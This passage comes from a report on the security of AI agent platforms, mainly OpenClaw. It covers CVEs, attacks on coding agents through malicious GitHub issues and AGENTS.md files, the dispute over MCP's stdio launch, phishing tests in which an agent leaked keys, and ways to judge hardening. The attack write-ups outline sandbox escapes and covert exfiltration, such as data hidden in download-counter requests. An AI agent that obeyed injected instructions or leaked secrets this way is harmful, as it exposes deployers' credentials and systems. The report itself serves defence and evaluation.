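| File-path gap when reading (CVE-2026-44113) | 7.7 | Files outside the sandbox |
| Variables filled in after the check (CVE-2026-44115) | 8.8 | API keys and other secrets |
| Owner field set by the sender (CVE-2026-44118) | 7.8 | Control of gateway settings and scheduled tasks |
| File-path gap when writing (CVE-2026-44112) | 9.6 | Changed settings or a backdoor on the host |

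A deployer who looked at these scores separately could underestimate the danger. Only a program already running on the machine can exploit the owner-field flaw, but a malicious plugin may be such a program. The file-path flaws let that plugin escape the sandbox that should contain it.

Cyera reports no attacks on real users. It told OpenClaw's maintainers about the four flaws in April 2026, and version 2026.4.22 fixed them all, according to The Next Web's *Four OpenClaw flaws let attackers steal data, escalate privileges, and plant backdoors*. Cyera published its findings on May 15, about three weeks after the fixes. It advised deployers to update OpenClaw and replace any key it could have reached, because a stolen key still works after an update.

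### Coding agents in automated build systems

Coding agents from three of the largest AI companies had similar mistakes. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) describes work that Elad Meged of the security company Novee presented at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. Meged tested the agents in automated build systems, which test and release software. These systems often hold keys that can change or publish the code, and there may be nobody to approve each action.

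Meged attacked each company's agent in the company's own code repository, with the agent's default settings, so the companies could not blame a customer for configuring it badly. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that an attack could begin with a single malicious GitHub issue, a bug report or request that outsiders can usually file on a public project.

Anthropic released several patches for Claude Code and assigned the identifier CVE-2026-54316. Its 23 checks for injected commands treated one option of the version-control program Git as harmless text, but Git interpreted it as the location of a program to run. Anthropic then removed the agent's access to the command line, but Meged extracted secrets through commands for reading data, which Claude Code approved automatically. His last method used Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable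 to malicious GitHub issues* explains that this method encoded the stolen data in requests to a repository there, and the public download counters revealed the data. Even an agent that can only read from the web can leak data, because its requests carry information.

Google tried to hide secrets from the commands that Gemini CLI ran by removing those secrets from each command's environment variables. But Linux can let a program read details of the program that started it, so commands could still read the secrets from Gemini CLI itself. Google gave the flaw a CVSS score of 10. It also changed how Gemini CLI decides what to trust when no user is present, even though this could break existing setups.

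OpenAI's build system ran Codex in two stages that shared a folder. During the first stage, an attacker could get instructions written into AGENTS.md, a file that gives Codex standing guidance about a project. The second stage, which had more privileges, loaded the file as trusted. OpenAI split the stages into isolated jobs and documented AGENTS.md as untrusted input.

Underhill lists a CVE for Anthropic's case but none for OpenAI's, and gives no explanation from OpenAI. The likely reason is that OpenAI corrected its own workflow and kept the feature involved, since Codex is supposed to load AGENTS.md. Other organisations had no fixed version to install, so they would have to separate the stages of their own workflows.

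This also qualifies Witts's statement that the vendors had patched all the flaws. Underhill reports that the researchers warned that organisations with similar multi-stage Codex workflows could still be vulnerable. Meged advises finding everything that a platform labels "safe", "read-only" or "pre-approved" and tracing what later steps do with it. In all three agents, a later step acted on an earlier decision with more power than that decision had allowed for.

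### Is MCP's local launch mechanism a vulnerability?

A platform starts a local MCP server by having the operating system run a command from the platform's settings. The platform and server then communicate through standard input and output (stdio), a text channel between a program and whatever started it. In April 2026, OX Security, which sells software-security products, argued that this mechanism is an architectural flaw in MCP.

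OX Security showed that Anthropic's official MCP code will run any command, whether or not the command starts an MCP server. If no server starts, the platform receives an error, but only after the command has run. Anyone who can change the command can therefore run programs with the platform's access.

The case for changing MCP itself is that every developer who builds on it has to find and control the same danger. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that also promotes its author's rival tool, says this is true of all ten official MCP code libraries. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* describes more than 30 disclosures to affected projects and successful tests on six live platforms, which are hard to explain as one careless team's mistake.

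Developers who know about the danger can still fail to control it. Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, allowed only certain commands and removed special characters. But one allowed command was npx, which runs other software, and OX Security used it to run a command that Flowise would otherwise have blocked. OX Security argued that changing the official libraries would protect every project built on them.

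Anthropic disagreed. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes Anthropic's reply to the researchers: "We do not consider this a valid security vulnerability". Anthropic reasoned that an attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". In another reply, which flyingpenguin quotes from the OX report, Anthropic wrote, "we believe that this design does represent a secure default".

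The case for this position is stronger than Anthropic's short replies suggest. The feature is meant to start programs. According to the security policy of the Model Context Protocol project, a malicious local server can already run any code "by virtue of being run". Checking that a command starts an MCP server would add little protection, because the platform has to run the program before exchanging messages with it, and a malicious program can follow the protocol.

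The MCP project's guidance recommends stdio for local servers because only the program that started the server can then access it. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) requires platforms that offer one-click installation to show the user the full command and get approval before running it. Delimarsky acknowledges that users may still approve a malicious command.

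Hirschberg, an executive at another security company, makes the best argument against singling out MCP. Git, npm, Docker and many other developer tools also run commands from files, and he considers this a vulnerability only when someone untrusted can change the file. He rates MCP's safeguards in Claude Desktop and Cursor as about average, since both ask for approval of each server and require a restart. He prefers the approach of direnv, which loads a project's settings and asks for approval again whenever the settings file changes.

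Both sides agree on what the code does and mainly dispute who must protect the command. Anthropic's answer works reasonably well for a developer who adds a server to their own computer and can see the change. But user approval could not protect Windsurf's user, who never saw the change, or the owner of a machine running LangFlow, where an attacker supplied the command without the owner being asked. OX Security says Windsurf was the only code editor where its attack needed no action by the user. The faults were in Windsurf and LangFlow, but an interface that makes such faults easy is also partly to blame.

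The remedies OX proposed would help to different degrees, but none would have protected every project instantly, contrary to the company's claim. A setting that developers must switch on before accepting commands from users would make the danger obvious, but it wouldn't block an attack once it was on. A list of permitted commands would repeat Flowise's mistake if it included npx. Limiting launches to servers described in a fixed manifest would be stronger, but someone would still have to decide which manifests to trust.

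Its figures also make the danger look larger than the evidence supports. The 150 million downloads appear to be the sum of the counts flyingpenguin gives for Anthropic's Python library (73 million), LiteLLM (57 million) and FastMCP (22 million). The last two depend on Anthropic's code, so one installation can count more than once. A download also doesn't show that an attacker can reach the command. According to flyingpenguin, the researchers confirmed 7,374 vulnerable public servers. The figure of 200,000 is an estimate.

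Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio but did not change the design. The evidence supports treating local launch as a dangerous feature that needs stronger safeguards, though it does not show that every platform using the feature is vulnerable.

### When a vendor calls dangerous behaviour intended

When a vendor considers a dangerous behaviour intended, it usually publishes neither an advisory nor a fixed version. Scanners that compare installed software with known CVEs then miss the problem, and updating does not remove it. In the MCP dispute, the CVEs belong to products such as LiteLLM and Windsurf, so a deployer who watched only for MCP advisories would miss them. When OX Security published its list of ten affected products, it marked only three as patched.

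The same gap exists when an agent decides whether code is safe to run. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* covers research on attackers who persuade the agent, rather than its user, that malicious code is harmless. The researchers noted that their report fell outside the vendors' security disclosure policies. The deployer still bears the risk, even if a vendor has good reasons for such a limit.

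Deployers can use a vendor's list of excluded reports to find the protections they must supply themselves. The Model Context Protocol policy, for instance, warns that stdio "is not a sandbox" and makes deployers responsible for isolating servers that should have fewer privileges. OpenClaw excludes most prompt injection reports, so its deployers must limit what a manipulated agent can do.

For local MCP servers, the most useful step is to control who can change the launch command. OX Security advises developers to let users choose only from a preset list of trusted commands. An agent should not be able to edit its own server settings, so a deployer can make the settings file read-only for the agent's account and have a person make changes from another account. Where this isn't possible, it is safest to assume that a successful prompt injection can run any program with the platform's access,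 and to keep valuable keys off that machine.

Deployers need to read a platform's defaults to see what is switched on and its documentation to see what the vendor refuses to protect. This differs from Meged's advice, quoted by Witts, to "read the defaults, not the documentation". Deployers also need to check again after major updates because a new version can change what the platform trusts, as Google's change to Gemini CLI showed.

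## What evidence shows that a platform has been hardened?

Hardening means changing software to remove weaknesses or to limit what an attacker gains by exploiting them. Few deployers have time to inspect the code for such changes, so they rely on signs visible from outside. The nine signs below are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to fake. This order is a judgement, since no study appears to have ranked them.

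### Statements by the maintainer

A private channel for reporting flaws is the easiest sign of hardening to fake. Many projects describe theirs in a file called SECURITY.md. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) describes a popular rating tool that gives credit just for having the file, but the file doesn't show that anyone reads the reports. A deployer can check ten recent advisories for acknowledgments of outside researchers, then search for those researchers' accounts of how long they waited for an answer.

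A published threat model lists the attacks that a project tries to stop and those it leaves to deployers. It shows where the maintainers drew the trust boundaries, but not whether the code enforces them. A deployer can test the threat model by reading three vulnerability reports that the maintainers rejected and checking whether the stated exclusions explain the rejections.

When a security policy excludes a type of attack, it can hide a design choice that affects how vulnerable an agent is to that attack. Christopher Lusk's *What I Learned Auditing 9 AI Agent Frameworks* (dated April 2025, probably a mistake for 2026) audits tools for building and running agents. In a separate experiment, Lusk tested LlamaIndex, software for building agents that search documents. Its security policy excludes prompt injection, and Lusk considers that exclusion reasonable. But when he planted instructions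 in a document, an agent that read the raw text picked the wrong tool in 50% to 83% of runs. When the software summarised the document first, the instructions had no measurable effect.

A long-term version is an older release line that maintainers keep repairing without adding features. It gives deployers security fixes without new behaviour to review. Maintainers can promise one and not keep it up, so deployers can check whether recent advisories for severe flaws list a fixed version on the older line, and whether that fix came out at about the same time as the newest line's. Even then, fixes for less serious flaws may never reach the older line.

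An honest incident report gives dates, affected versions, the cause, the number of people affected and what has changed since. It shows that the maintainers investigated and were willing to publish embarrassing facts, but it can't reveal incidents they missed or concealed. A report's length proves little. OpenAI published a 38-page report on an incident involving Hugging Face, according to tl;dr sec's *Hugging Face Technical Report, AWSHound, OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10*, but a careful reader would still want Hugging Face's account. A deployer can compare the dates in the two accounts and check the release notes for the promised changes.

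### Records that outsiders can compare

The time from report to fix is harder to fake because the researcher who reported the flaw also knows the report date. OpenClaw's maintainers patched three of Lusk's findings within hours. By contrast, tl;dr sec quotes the security company Varonis as saying that it reported a Copilot flaw to Microsoft in December 2025 and that patches shipped on August 18, 2026.

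Fast fixes show that someone is available to make repairs, but the repairs may be incomplete. Lusk found two more OpenClaw flaws by looking for variants of ones the project had just fixed. To quickly check how fast a project fixes flaws, a deployer can take the five latest severe advisories, find the report dates in researchers' write-ups and the fix dates in the release notes, and record the median and longest times from report to fix. The advisory's date is a poor substitute for the report date because maintainers often publish advisories after the fix.

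Signed releases let a deployer confirm that a file came from a particular key or account and that nobody has altered it since. Provenance adds verifiable information about who built the software and from what source. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) explains that a provenance record can also cover the build instructions, settings and hashes of other software that went into the release. Neither a signature nor provenance shows that the code is safe. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) found provenance for only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages in four registries, including npm and its Python counterpart, PyPI.

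Provenance should help most when an attacker steals a maintainer's password or publishing key and uploads a release by hand. *Software Supply Chain Smells* (2026) notes that the attackers who compromised Nx, a build tool, published their version without provenance. The package manager pnpm can be set to refuse a release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier one.

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested that rule against real attacks on npm packages. Only 17.5% of the attacked packages had any earlier evidence to compare with. In a closer study of past incidents, the rule flagged 17 malicious releases, but the attackers could have got 15 of them through by using the access they already had to add evidence. Waiting a day before installing new releases would have kept out 36 of 41 malicious releases.

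The rule also blocked legitimate releases. Among the 1,000 most popular npm packages, 16 failed to install, 14 of them because of one security fix that a maintainer had published by hand for an older version. A tool that checks provenance can therefore flag a project for supporting a long-term version. To check a platform, a deployer can open its page in the package registry, confirm that the provenance lists the project's real repository, and look for unexplained gaps in provenance over the last ten releases.

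An independent audit shows that someone examined a particular version of the platform. It doesn't cover anything outside its scope or anything the maintainers have added since. A retest, in which the auditor attacks the repaired version, shows whether the fixes work. The retest should also cover similar code elsewhere, because CertiK found the same path-check mistakes in several OpenClaw modules.

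An audit that finds no flaws is strong evidence of safety only if the search was thorough. Lusk found no flaws in two of the nine frameworks he examined, CrewAI and IronClaw, and credits IronClaw's result to its use of the programming language Rust. These results are weak evidence of safety, because he describes himself as relatively new to security research and covered all nine frameworks in a month, little more than three days each. A deployer can get the full report from the auditor, note the version audited, the parts excluded, the days spent and the status of each finding, and compare that version with the one they plan to install.

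### Tests that anyone can repeat

Safe defaults are hard to fake because a deployer can test them. They can install the platform on a disposable virtual machine with dummy files, keep the default settings, and ask the agent to read a file outside its project, run a harmless command and fetch a web page. The results show how that version behaves for a new user, but not how it behaves after later updates or the deployer's own changes.

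Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026) report in *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* that the controls that could contain an agent are often off by default, optional, or behind a paywall. They advise buyers to score each agent twice, once as the vendor ships it and once as the customer will configure it.

Repeated attack tests by outsiders are the sign of hardening that is most difficult to fake, provided the testers choose their own attacks, publish every result and test later versions too. Each test shows how well one configuration withstands deliberate attack.

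Varonis ran four phishing simulations against an OpenClaw email agent, using models from Google and OpenAI. According to tl;dr sec, the agent sent cloud keys and passwords to an outsider who described an emergency, and customer data to someone who asked for it casually. It recognised the other two attacks, which were more technical, but only after interacting with the attacker's pages. Although these tests exposed weaknesses, four scenarios are far too few to show that an agent is safe.

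In a larger test, more than 2,000 people spent a week trying to make another OpenClaw assistant leak a file of secrets, but the test covered only one setup and one file. A deployer should look for tests of at least two versions by people the maintainer didn't pay. The write-ups should include the model, the settings, the number of attempts, and whether the testers repeated attacks that had worked before.

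### How to read a CVE count

A project's CVE count can rise because its code is careless, because people are examining it more closely, or because its maintainers have begun to publish flaws that they once fixed quietly. A deployer can't tell which from the count alone.

*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) collected 602 OpenClaw advisories published between January 31 and May 15, 2026, or nearly six a day. For projects with no advisories, Neelou and colleagues advise buyers to "read a clean record as unexamined, not safe." Published counts also lag behind what researchers know. When Lusk wrote up his audit, maintainers had accepted and patched only six of the 18 advisories he had filed.

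Ratios are more informative, especially three of them:

- the share of severe flaws that attackers used before a fix existed
- the share of severe flaws that had a fix on the day the advisory came out
- the share of severe flaws that repeat a mistake the project had already fixed elsewhere

They should cover only severe flaws, because a project could improve its ratios by publishing many trivial advisories.

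Suppose one project has 10 severe advisories and another has 60. In the first, attackers exploited three of the flaws (30%) before a fix existed, and five (50%) repeat an earlier mistake. In the second, attackers exploited one (under 2%) before a fix existed, and six (10%) are repeats. The second project is probably better maintained despite having more advisories, although some early attacks may have gone unnoticed.

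To find recurring flaws, someone has to sort the advisories by cause. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) did this for 470 advisories and identified recurring design flaws, such as trusting identities that senders could change. The share of advisories that outsiders can trace to a specific code change is quicker to measure. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* could not recover the fix for 130 of its 602 advisories, leaving about 78% that a deployer could check.

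### What the rating scales measure

Several organisations offer ready-made scales and lists. They rate different things, and some don't rate software at all.

| Scale or list | Producer | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) | Security practices visible in a code repository | 0 to 10 |
| SLSA | OpenSSF | Protection against tampering with software | Levels |
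| AI Maturity Assessment | OWASP, an open security community | How an organisation manages AI | Three levels in each domain |
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | OWASP | Risks of AI agents | No score |
| Agentic Skills Top 10 | OWASP | Risks of skills | No score |
| AI Risk Quadrant | Adversa AI and outside contributors | Agents in their default configuration | A score and one of four categories |
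| RiskRubric v2 | Cloud Security Alliance | Models, MCP servers and agents | 0 to 100, with a grade from A to F |

Scorecard runs 18 automatic checks, for example on whether a second person reviews code changes. Zahan and colleagues explain that the overall score is an average of the results, weighted 10 for critical checks, 7.5 for high-risk ones, 5 for medium and 2.5 for low. A result of −1 means the check was inconclusive, and it doesn't count against the project. Low overall scores are common. *Operationalizing Research Software for Supply Chain Security* (2026) found a median of 3.9 for projects of the Apache Software Foundation, a long-established open-source organisation, and 2.9 for research software.

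*Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software* (2025) describes SLSA as a threat model combined with security controls that a project can adopt in stages. A higher SLSA level means better protection against tampering, but a carefully built malicious plugin could still reach a high level. The paper also matches Scorecard's checks to SLSA's threats and concludes that Scorecard is an adequate tool for assessing supply-chain security. This matching shows that Scorecard and SLSA address similar threats, but not that a high Scorecard score prevents attacks.

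Maturity models are the easiest evidence to misuse, because their name suggests that they rate products. OWASP's model dates from August 2025, according to Cycode's *5 AI Security Maturity Models Compared*. It covers areas such as governance, privacy and operations, and an organisation can complete it through a short questionnaire or a detailed audit, as Tripwire's *Understanding OWASP AI Maturity Assessment* explains. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model* states that it does not measure the maturity of any single AI project, so a company could reach the top level and still install an unsafe platform.

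OWASP's two Top 10 lists help people decide what to look for. More than 100 people contributed to the agentic applications list, and its reviewers included people from the US standards agency NIST and the European Commission (OWASP, 2025). The skills list is newer and less settled. In version 1.0, the fifth risk was unsafe deserialization, which means loading stored data in a way that can run hidden code (OWASP, 2026). By August, tl;dr sec listed untrusted external instructions fifth. A vendor that says it "covers the Top 10" should name the version.

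### Adversa's AI Risk Quadrant

The AI Risk Quadrant is a detailed attempt to compare agents. Adversa AI (2026), which leads the project, sells attack testing and protection for agents. AI models gather public documents about each agent and assign the scores, and people review flagged results before publication. The June 2026 edition rates 100 agents on attack surface (A, how easily someone could compromise the agent), blast radius (B, how much damage would follow) and defence controls (D). Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* combines them as follows:

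Score = B × (A × D/7 + 5) / (A + 5)

A and B run from 1 to 10, and D from 0 to 15. Higher scores are meant to be better, and Adversa labels scores of 6 or more "minimal risk". But the score also rises with the damage an agent can do. When D is 7, the score equals B, the blast radius. An agent with a blast radius of 3.5 then scores 3.5, which Adversa calls "high risk", while an equally defended agent that could do twice as much damage scores 7 and counts as "minimal risk".

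Adversa says the score measures how much capability an organisation can adopt when its defences match its exposure. That may suit a buyer who wants a powerful agent, but it makes the risk labels misleading. Reading the three parts separately is safer.

Published attacks and CVEs also raise an agent's attack-surface score, but a lack of research does not. An unstudied agent can therefore look safer than one that researchers have examined, a mistake Neelou and colleagues warn buyers about.

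Adversa's press release says that 98% of agents "ship critically vulnerable out of the box", but the figure counts agents with the lethal trifecta, a dangerous combination of abilities rather than a demonstrated flaw. Neelou and colleagues also report that 83% of claimed defences are not publicly verifiable. Those defences may work, but a buyer would have to trust the vendor. The scale sensibly limits the credit for controls that outsiders can't check. Adversa AI's *Attack Surface × Blast Radius × Defense Controls* also says that the ratings don't replace a buyer's own evaluation.

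### RiskRubric v2

RiskRubric's first version rated only AI models. The Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026), released on June 4, extends it to MCP servers and agents. *RiskRubric Updates* (Catteddu, 2026) lists six categories, with security weighted at 20% and transparency, reliability, privacy, safety and excessive agency (acting beyond the intended scope) at 16% each. The Alliance adjusts these weights for each type of product.

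Outside companies run the tests. They must keep the raw results for audit and disclose when they are rating their own products. A confidence index accounts for how many separate companies contributed to a score. Agreement between companies would be reassuring, but they all use the same checklist, so they could all miss the same problem.

PointGuard AI helped write the criteria for MCP servers and plans to supply ratings of them. Its *We Tested 36,500 Public MCP Servers* used the company's own scoring method and rated 67% of 36,527 servers unsafe for enterprise use. Without data on later attacks, nobody can tell whether the servers with bad scores are the ones that get compromised.

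### Has any score predicted compromises?

A scale is useful for prediction only if it gives worse scores to projects that attackers later compromise. No published study appears to have shown this for any scale in the table. The closest tests come from older package ecosystems, and their results are mixed.

Zahan and colleagues compared total Scorecard scores with reported vulnerabilities in 2,422 npm and PyPI packages. Each extra point was associated with 0.5 more vulnerabilities, probably because popular projects have better practices and also attract more scrutiny, an explanation that *DCI* (2026) repeats. The total score explained only 4% of the variation in vulnerabilities. The sample included only packages with at least one reported vulnerability, so the study couldn't show whether good practices help a project avoid them altogether.

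A larger study of 146,951 npm packages, *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025), found the opposite. After adjusting for differences such as age, size and downloads, it found that projects with above-median Scorecard scores had on average 1.9 fewer open vulnerabilities than those below the median. They also took about 75 days longer to replace vulnerable components, though a simpler analysis had suggested they were faster. Scorecard's usual total includes a check for open vulnerabilities, so having fewer of them could itself have raised a project's score. Neither study measured compromises.

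The most direct test against malicious packages was of SourceRank, a score that combines 18 measures of popularity and quality. Montaruli, Ponta and colleagues (2025), in *SourceBroken*, collected 122,398 new PyPI packages, of which 210 were malicious. They measured how well SourceRank identified malicious packages using F1, which combines the share of flagged packages that are malicious with the share of malicious packages that get flagged. SourceRank's best F1 was 14.87%, out of a possible 100%.

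SourceRank had looked much better on an older dataset, mainly because it subtracts points after a registry removes a package, so its scores partly reflected malicious packages that someone had already found. Only six of the 210 new malicious packages had that penalty after five months. Publishers can also fake much of the score. Linking to someone else's popular repository lets them influence five of the 18 measures, including stars and contributors. Anyone testing an agent scale should record the scores before the attacks happen and check which parts a publisher controls.

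### A scoring sheet

Until a scale passes such a test, a deployer is better off recording each sign separately, with the version and date. "Absent" means that the deployer found nothing or that a claim failed its check. The other three marks need progressively stronger evidence.

| Evidence | Claimed | Verified | Retested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channel | A policy gives a contact | A researcher describes getting an answer | Other researchers later report the same |
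| Threat model | The maintainer publishes one | It lists exclusions that match past decisions | It still matches after a major release |
| Long-term version | The maintainer promises support | A recent severe fix reached the older line | Later severe fixes did too |
| Incident reports | The maintainer publishes one | An outside account agrees with it | The promised changes hold up in a later version |
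| Time to fix | The maintainer states a target | Researchers' dates and release dates support it | A later set of advisories gives similar times |
| Signed releases with provenance | The maintainer says releases have it | The record names the right repository | The last ten releases have no unexplained gaps |
| Independent audit | The maintainer names an auditor | The full report gives scope, version and findings | The auditor confirms the fixes |
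| Safe defaults | The documentation describes them | A fresh installation blocks the test requests | It still does after an update |
| Outside attack tests | The maintainer quotes a result | Testers publish their method and all results | Testers repeat the attacks on a later version |

In its *Self-Assessment Tool* (2026), the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, tells organisations to rate any capability without documented evidence no higher than the second of five stages.

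The sheet has no total because a total would let strong items hide a weak one. If all 18 Scorecard checks return a result, a project that scores zero for code review and full marks for everything else still gets 9.3 out of 10. A project that fails only the check for dangerous automated build workflows, the only critical check, gets 9.0. Zahan and Williams found that 74.6% of repositories scored zero for code review, but only 25 repositories had a total of zero. Under RiskRubric's basic weights, a product with no points for security could still reach 80 out of 100.

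An attacker needs only one way in, so a good incident report can't make up for a gateway that accepts commands from strangers. Before filling in the sheet, a deployer should decide which items must be at least "verified" for the intended use, and treat a lower mark on any of them as a reason to stop or add protection. For a project that changes as quickly as OpenClaw, the deployer should fill in a new sheet after each major release.

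## How far did OpenClaw mature in its first year?

Developer Peter Steinberger started OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025. By August 26, 2026, its repository had about 388,000 stars and more than 80,000 commits, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026). *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) notes that companies often imitate or copy influential open-source agents when they build their own, so OpenClaw's flaws can spread beyond its users.

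Within a year the project gained paid staff, a detailed threat model, a stricter release process and an outside audit. Its default settings improved less, and new features for teams strained a design meant for one trusted person.

### From one developer to a foundation

Steinberger first called the project Clawdbot, then Moltbot. On February 14, 2026, shortly after the project surged in popularity, he announced that he was joining OpenAI. SecurityWeek's *OpenClaw Security Issues Continue as SecureClaw Open Source Tool Debuts* (2026) reports that the project began moving to a foundation, with money and technical help from OpenAI. An early version of OpenClaw's security policy offered researchers no payment for reports because the project had no budget for it.

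At first, Steinberger made every release alone. In *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, a post on OpenClaw's blog with figures to April 30, he writes that a second person had begun sharing the work and that most maintainers had day jobs. The foundation, a US non-profit, later hired its first full-time team. OpenClaw's announcement names six engineers and four people in operations. None of the ten has a security title, but the Chinese technology company Tencent has added full-time maintainers who work on security and ClawHub.

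The project still depends heavily on OpenAI. Steinberger makes the main technical decisions while working there, and OpenAI is a major donor that also supplies model use and a code scanner. The University of Michigan gives more money than OpenAI, and the foundation wants OpenClaw to be neutral among AI companies. OpenAI's role doesn't show that it decides which flaws get fixed, but the project would struggle if OpenAI withdrew its support.

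More people also meant more work for the maintainers. They told GitHub that some contributors had opened hundreds of code submissions at once, and that others had copied people's submissions to earn badges for accepted work. The maintainers had been using those badges as a sign that a contributor could be trusted.

### A threat model that kept changing

OpenClaw's early security policy excluded reports about gateways exposed to the public internet, uses that the documentation advised against, and prompt injection of any kind. A later version also excluded attacks between people who share a gateway without trusting each other, and attacks that require write access to OpenClaw's own files. Another later version treats installed plugins as trusted, so a plugin that steals files does not count as a flaw in OpenClaw unless it gets past a restriction.

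They also narrowed the exclusion for prompt injection, which now counts if it bypasses a policy, a login check or the sandbox. This is an improvement, because if a web page can get an agent to escape its sandbox, the sandbox has a fault, whether or not the model is also at fault.

The rule on plugins fits OpenClaw's design, since native plugins run inside the gateway's own process. But under this rule, a campaign like ClawHavoc could harm many users without adding any advisories to the platform's record. Steinberger reports that the maintainers have moved functions from the core into plugins, which leaves less code for an attacker to target. Users who install those plugins add much of that code back, and the policy assumes the plugins are trusted.

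### How a release gets out

The maintainers had reason to tighten their release process. After releasing versions 2026.4.24 and 2026.4.29 in late April, they published a post on the OpenClaw blog called "OpenClaw Had a Rough Week".

By October, the release process was much stricter. According to OpenClaw's *Release policy*, a new version normally goes to volunteers as a beta first. Before it becomes the stable version, it must pass long-running tests, performance checks, and installation and upgrade tests on Linux, Windows and macOS. If a test fails, the person leading the release must decide whether the fault is real or the test is unreliable. They can rerun an unreliable test at most twice, and a required test that keeps failing blocks the release.

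The maintainers sign each release, and their publishing system rejects unsigned ones. They never replace a published version, so a fix always gets a new version number. OpenClaw's *Versioned state, guarded upgrades* adds that releases carry provenance through npm and Sigstore, a public signing service.

OpenClaw's maintainers never delay a release because of a known vulnerability in third-party code it depends on; they ship the fix afterwards. They do stop a release if a dependency contains known malware. The vulnerability policy keeps urgent fixes from waiting behind minor ones, but it also allows a stable release to contain a serious published flaw. Each release comes with a list of these flaws, which deployers can read before installing.

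### What do 1,309 security reports show?

Steinberger's post counts 1,309 security advisories between January 10 and April 30, 2026, nearly 12 a day. Most were private reports that never became public. The maintainers published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. He emphasizes that they closed 87% of the reports labelled critical.

| Severity label | Received | Published | Closed as invalid | Neither |
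|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 109 | 14 (13%) | 95 (87%) | 0 |
| Everything else | 1,200 | 521 (43%) | 651 (54%) | 28 (2%) |
| Total | 1,309 | 535 (41%) | 746 (57%) | 28 (2%) |

Steinberger blames a flood of poor reports. In some, the supposed flaw was that an agent could run commands, which is its purpose, or that someone who already had the access token could misuse it. Other projects had the same trouble. In January, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their reward programme after receiving too many plausible but worthless reports.

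Such reports are so often labeled critical partly because AI models overstate severity. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes using AI models to look for flaws in 19 open-source projects. Without guidance, the models rated everything as critical. Researchers also benefit from dramatic findings. In February, the security company AISLE advertised itself as the largest single source of OpenClaw advisories, with 15 of the 73 then public. Those 15 were real flaws, though, and one had a CVSS score of 9.4.

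One objection to Steinberger's reading is that the people who closed the reports also wrote the rules for closing them. He says himself that maintainers can cite SECURITY.md when they reject a report. A researcher can describe OpenClaw's behaviour correctly and still have the report closed as invalid because that behaviour is expected under the policy. This would affect critical reports most, since a flaw is usually rated critical because it lets an outsider take control of a machine, and the policy excludes several ways that can happen, such as prompt injection and exposed gateways.

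The severity labels may also distort the rejection rate, because Steinberger gives them as they stood when he counted, and maintainers can change a label while handling a report. If they accepted a critical report but lowered its severity before publishing it, it would appear among the 521 lesser advisories instead of the 14 critical ones. The rejection rate for reports that arrived as critical could therefore be lower than 87%.

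Both explanations are probably partly right, and the totals don't show how much each accounts for. Outsiders can't check, because GitHub keeps closed private reports hidden. The maintainers could resolve much of the disagreement by letting an outside reviewer sort a random sample of 100 closed reports into three groups: false, duplicate, and true but excluded. If the last group were small, Steinberger's account would be well supported.

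Even by their own rules, the maintainers accepted 535 flaws in 16 weeks, nearly five a day. Steinberger says incoming reports have dropped significantly because of hardening, but he gives no monthly figures, and stricter rules could also have put researchers off. Publication doesn't seem to have slowed at first. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* found 602 advisories by May 15, so if the two counts are comparable, at least 67 appeared in the next 15 days. Disclosures continued after that. The security tracker of NixOS, a version of Linux, lists a flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.6.6 that let someone with limited access reach network addresses the deployer had blocked.

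The count is also a poor measure of the marketplace's security. According to ClawHub's *Security*, its operators do not publish flaws in the ClawHub service by default, because they can fix them centrally without users having to update.

### The Trail of Bits audit

In September 2026, the maintainers published the results of an audit by Trail of Bits. The work was supported through Patch the Planet, a programme in which the auditors use OpenAI's models, with the company's backing, to find and fix flaws in open-source software. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-written summary of the maintainers' account, reports 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, of which two were rated high, 16 medium, six low and none critical.

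The auditors first used OpenAI's Codex to search for flaws, then had people review what it found. On other projects in the programme, Trail of Bits has used AI models to feed programs malformed input, look for flaws similar to old ones, and compare programs that should behave identically. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* explains that Trail of Bits engineers reproduce each finding, remove duplicates, reassess its severity and check it against the project's own threat model.

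That last check removes many false alarms, but if the auditors accepted OpenClaw's exclusions, it would also have kept any dangerous behaviour that the policy permits out of the 24. The absence of critical findings is good news about the code, but it doesn't show that the maintainers chose the right trust boundaries.

The flaws had several recurring causes:

- **Lost permissions.** When an agent's request passed through several steps, the limits on the original request did not always go with it.
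- **Several names for one thing.** OpenClaw sometimes had more than one internal name for the same item, so a rule that covered one name could miss another.
- **A check that didn't match the action.** OpenClaw checked one resource or action and then used a different one.
- **Access that outlived its removal.** A long-running task could keep permissions that the deployer had since taken away.

CertiK reported lost restrictions in March, and Cyera found mismatches between checks and actions in April. The maintainers had fixed particular cases before Trail of Bits began its audit, but not the underlying mistakes. Further findings of the same kind don't prove that the code hadn't improved, since auditors deliberately look for variants of known flaws. OpenClaw's security roadmap starts with limits on file access and describes some of its plans as still research.

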